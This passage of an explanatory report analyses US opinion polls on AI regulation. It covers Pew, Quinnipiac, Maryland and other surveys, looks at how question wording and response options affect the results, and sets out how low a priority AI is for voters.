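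The Fox News results also show that worry about AI differs from demand for regulation. Among voters under 30, 69% thought regulation was urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 and over. Yet Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that adults under 30 were more likely than those 50 and older to expect AI to have a negative effect on society (48% versus 37%).

### Whether the choice of answers inflates the worry

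Pew offered no middle answer such as "about right", so some people with no real complaint may have picked a side.

Two pollsters, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Noble Predictive Insights, have offered a middle answer. Annenberg did so in its survey of early 2026, and Noble did so in a survey of 2,585 people on June 1–4 for the news service The Center Square. Noble reported results for registered voters. The table compares both pollsters' results with Pew's and Quinnipiac's.

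| | Too little, or not enough | About right, or enough | Too much | No opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew, August 2024 (what government will do) | 58% | Not offered | 21% | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 (what it is doing) | 74% | 13% | Not offered | 13% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 (what it has done) | 65% | 26% | 8% | About 1% |
| The Center Square, June (how much regulation there is) | 45% | 23% | 13% | About 19% |

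The answers offered clearly affect the results. In the two polls with a middle option, 34% and 36% of people chose either "about right" or "too much". People with either view would presumably have told Quinnipiac that the government was doing enough, but only 13% of its respondents said so. Quinnipiac's 74% is therefore probably a high estimate of dissatisfaction.

A middle option doesn't seem to draw proportionally more people from the pro-regulation side than from the other. In Pew's survey, worry about too little regulation outnumbered worry about too much by 2.8 to 1. In the Center Square and Annenberg polls, which offered a middle option, the ratios were 3.5 to 1 and about 8 to 1. If Pew's two-way choice pushed people without firm views into picking a side, it seems to have raised worry about too much regulation at least as much, proportionally, as worry about too little. The comparison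 is rough because the polls had different dates and samples, and only Pew asked about the future.

The Center Square's *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence* reports a much higher figure from a question with different wording, with 64% of registered voters in favor of regulation. That figure combines the voters who chose either of two statements. The first, that AI threatens humanity and the federal government must regulate the industry, was chosen by 33%. The second, that AI will eliminate many jobs but doesn't threaten humanity, and that the government must regulate the industry, was chosen by 31%. Another 20% chose one of two statements against regulation. Some voters who fear for jobs may have chosen the second statement for its claim about jobs rather than its call for regulation.

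Measuring these effects reliably requires an experiment in which a pollster randomly gives half the sample Pew's wording and the other half a version that offers "about the right amount". Nobody appears to have published one for this question.

### When regulation has a cost

A question that pairs regulation with a drawback, such as slower progress or losing ground to China, is a harder test of support for regulation than one that mentions no drawback.

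Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7, 2026, to choose between stricter AI rules and the American lead over China. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority preferred stricter rules, even if the country might lose its lead. In a March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters, a majority also preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive. However, a majority in that survey also wanted to maintain the lead and slow China's development of AI.

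Republican support may be weaker than the overall figures suggest. Swartz describes majority support for stricter rules across parties in 2025, but for 2026 writes only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, which could be true without a majority.

Two other polls found even larger majorities with milder wording. In a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Public Citizen dates to September 2025, 80% of adults and 79% of Republicans said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. But people can support maintaining rules without wanting stricter ones. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 voters favored careful development to manage risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. A voter could want companies to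 be careful without wanting new laws, and the same poll found little agreement on who should regulate AI.

Fox News also asked voters about priorities in May 2026, and 80% put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation. Democrats (83%) and Republicans (77%) differed little.

These results are good evidence that people still worry about lax regulation when reminded of the general downside of stricter rules. They are weaker evidence of what people would personally give up for those rules. Falling behind China is a possible and distant loss, and none of these questions mentioned a loss that respondents would bear themselves, such as a more expensive product or a lost job in their town.

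### When people consider a particular rule

Support for regulation in general seems to grow once people see a specific rule, at least with the rules that pollsters have tried.

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that advocates regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters, with a margin of error of ±4.2 points. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that 68% supported a formal government review of the most advanced AI models before their wide release, including 76% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans and 63% of independents. Eight days before the survey began, President Trump had signed an executive order asking developers to submit models for review voluntarily. The proposal went further, so support for it is a fairly direct sign of demand for stricter rules. However, the group has an interest in the result, and people tend to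 support a safety check when a question simply describes it and asks whether they favor it.

Quinnipiac has no such interest, and it let respondents reject regulation outright. It asked what the federal government should do about AI-generated images and audio in political ads. Among respondents, 38% wanted a ban, 45% wanted to require disclosure, and only 11% said the government should not regulate them. Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to choose no regulation (12% of each), though more Democrats than Republicans wanted a ban (45% against 32%).

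Support was lower in another poll that asked a simpler question. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reported that 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favored regulating AI. Republicans were slightly more supportive, the reverse of the pattern in Pew's surveys. The gap is small and may be due to chance, but it is another reason not to assume that every question about regulation measures the same opinion.

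### The Maryland survey

The most demanding test is a survey of 3,610 registered voters that the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation conducted on February 16–23, 2024, six months before Pew's. Respondents read a briefing on AI's benefits and risks, then judged arguments for and against a specific proposal before giving their own view.

The proposal would require AI programs used for important decisions, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical coverage, to pass tests run by the government or an independent third party before general use. Respondents read five arguments for the proposal and five against, alternating between the two sides. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence*, between 81% and 87% found each supporting argument at least somewhat convincing, compared with between 49% and 66% for each opposing argument.

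The most convincing argument against the proposal was that it would give federal officials excessive power and let them insert their own bias into the tests. It convinced 66% of voters, including 68% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats, and it was the last argument they read before deciding. Even so, 80.5% favored the proposal. The two shares add up to about 147%, so at least about 47% of voters found the argument convincing and still favored the proposal. Among Republicans, 76% were in favor, so by the same calculation at least 44% held both views.

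This is strong evidence against the idea that people who distrust the government will turn against a concrete rule. There are three qualifications.

- Some of the support was lukewarm. Respondents also rated the proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable", and 70.5% rated it above 5. At least 10% of voters therefore favored a proposal that they considered tolerable at best.
- The supporting arguments had better material. They described thousands of people wrongly accused of unemployment fraud and patients wrongly denied medical coverage, while the opposing arguments were mostly about general effects on innovation and the market.
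- An independent body could run the tests, so a voter didn't have to trust the government's own testers to support the proposal.

Voters also supported letting the government audit programs already in use or hire third parties to do it, with 77% in favor overall and 74% among Republicans. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a later survey by CISSM, a research center at the same university, reports that majorities of both parties also favored five proposals before Congress, even though Americans were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation.

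Opponents of regulation have published little polling that counters this. The Cicero Institute, a free-market think tank, polled voters in early 2025, and even it found little enthusiasm for AI. Its *2025 National Artificial Intelligence Poll* (2025) found that 9% of voters were excited, 31% were cautiously optimistic and 32% were nervous. These answers describe voters' mood and don't show whether the same voters wanted more rules.

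### How people can want rules from a regulator they doubt

In Pew's August 2024 survey, 58% of adults worried more about too little regulation, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government as a regulator. At least 20% of adults must have been in both groups (58 + 62 − 100), and the share could be as high as 58%.

People who expect the government to regulate AI badly have good reason to worry that it will do too little, whether because lawmakers don't understand the technology or because companies talk them out of acting. Low confidence in the government may therefore be one cause of the worry. That low confidence has persisted since Pew's survey. In January 2026, Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a figure it described as largely consistent since 2023.

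Distrust may have more effect on whom people want in charge. In the May 2026 Fox News poll, 54% of voters said the tech industry should have a great deal of responsibility for AI regulation, compared with 51% for the federal government and 39% for state governments. In the Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests. Because voters are divided on who should regulate AI, Pew's 58% does not by itself show support for a new federal agency.

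### How AI ranks among voters' concerns

The polls on regulation cover AI alone. When voters have to rank it against other issues, they give it a much lower priority than those polls would suggest, which is the best evidence that the worry is weakly held.

Pew surveyed 3,554 adults on July 6–12, 2026, about the coming congressional elections. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that voters most wanted candidates to talk about the economy, and many specifically mentioned prices. Among adults, 49% were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy. More were very concerned about the cost of gas (56%) and electricity (54%), and still larger majorities about the cost of healthcare, food and housing. Slightly fewer (44%) were very concerned about people being unable to find work.

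On election day in November, about 4 in 10 voters in the AP Voter Poll named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026). That left roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues, including AI.

Congressional staff had expected voters to give AI low priority. *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior staffers by Punchbowl News, found that only 6% predicted AI or data centers would be among voters' top three issues, while 93% predicted inflation and the cost of living. Such predictions influence which bills members of Congress pursue, though they are only guesses about voters.

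The parties also gave voters little guidance on AI. Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Someone who cares a great deal about regulation may be unable to vote on it if neither party offers what they want.

Data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, are the most likely exception. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that big majorities of voters in its exit polls opposed building them in their community. But this opposition is weak evidence of support for regulating AI itself. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of adults opposed a local data center, and the reasons opponents most often chose from a list were electricity costs (72%) and water use (64%).

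People can sincerely support AI regulation even if it is a low priority for them. The Maryland respondents had time to change their minds and mostly stayed in favor. But because the issue is a low priority, a legislator who votes against AI rules probably risks little at the next election, even in a district where most people would have preferred those rules.

### How to cite the figure

The safest citation keeps Pew's comparison between two worries and leaves out any claim about what people want. For the 2024 survey, it could read:

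In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults on August 12–18, 2024, 58% said they were more concerned that the US government would not go far enough in regulating the use of AI, 21% were more concerned that it would go too far, and 21% were not sure.
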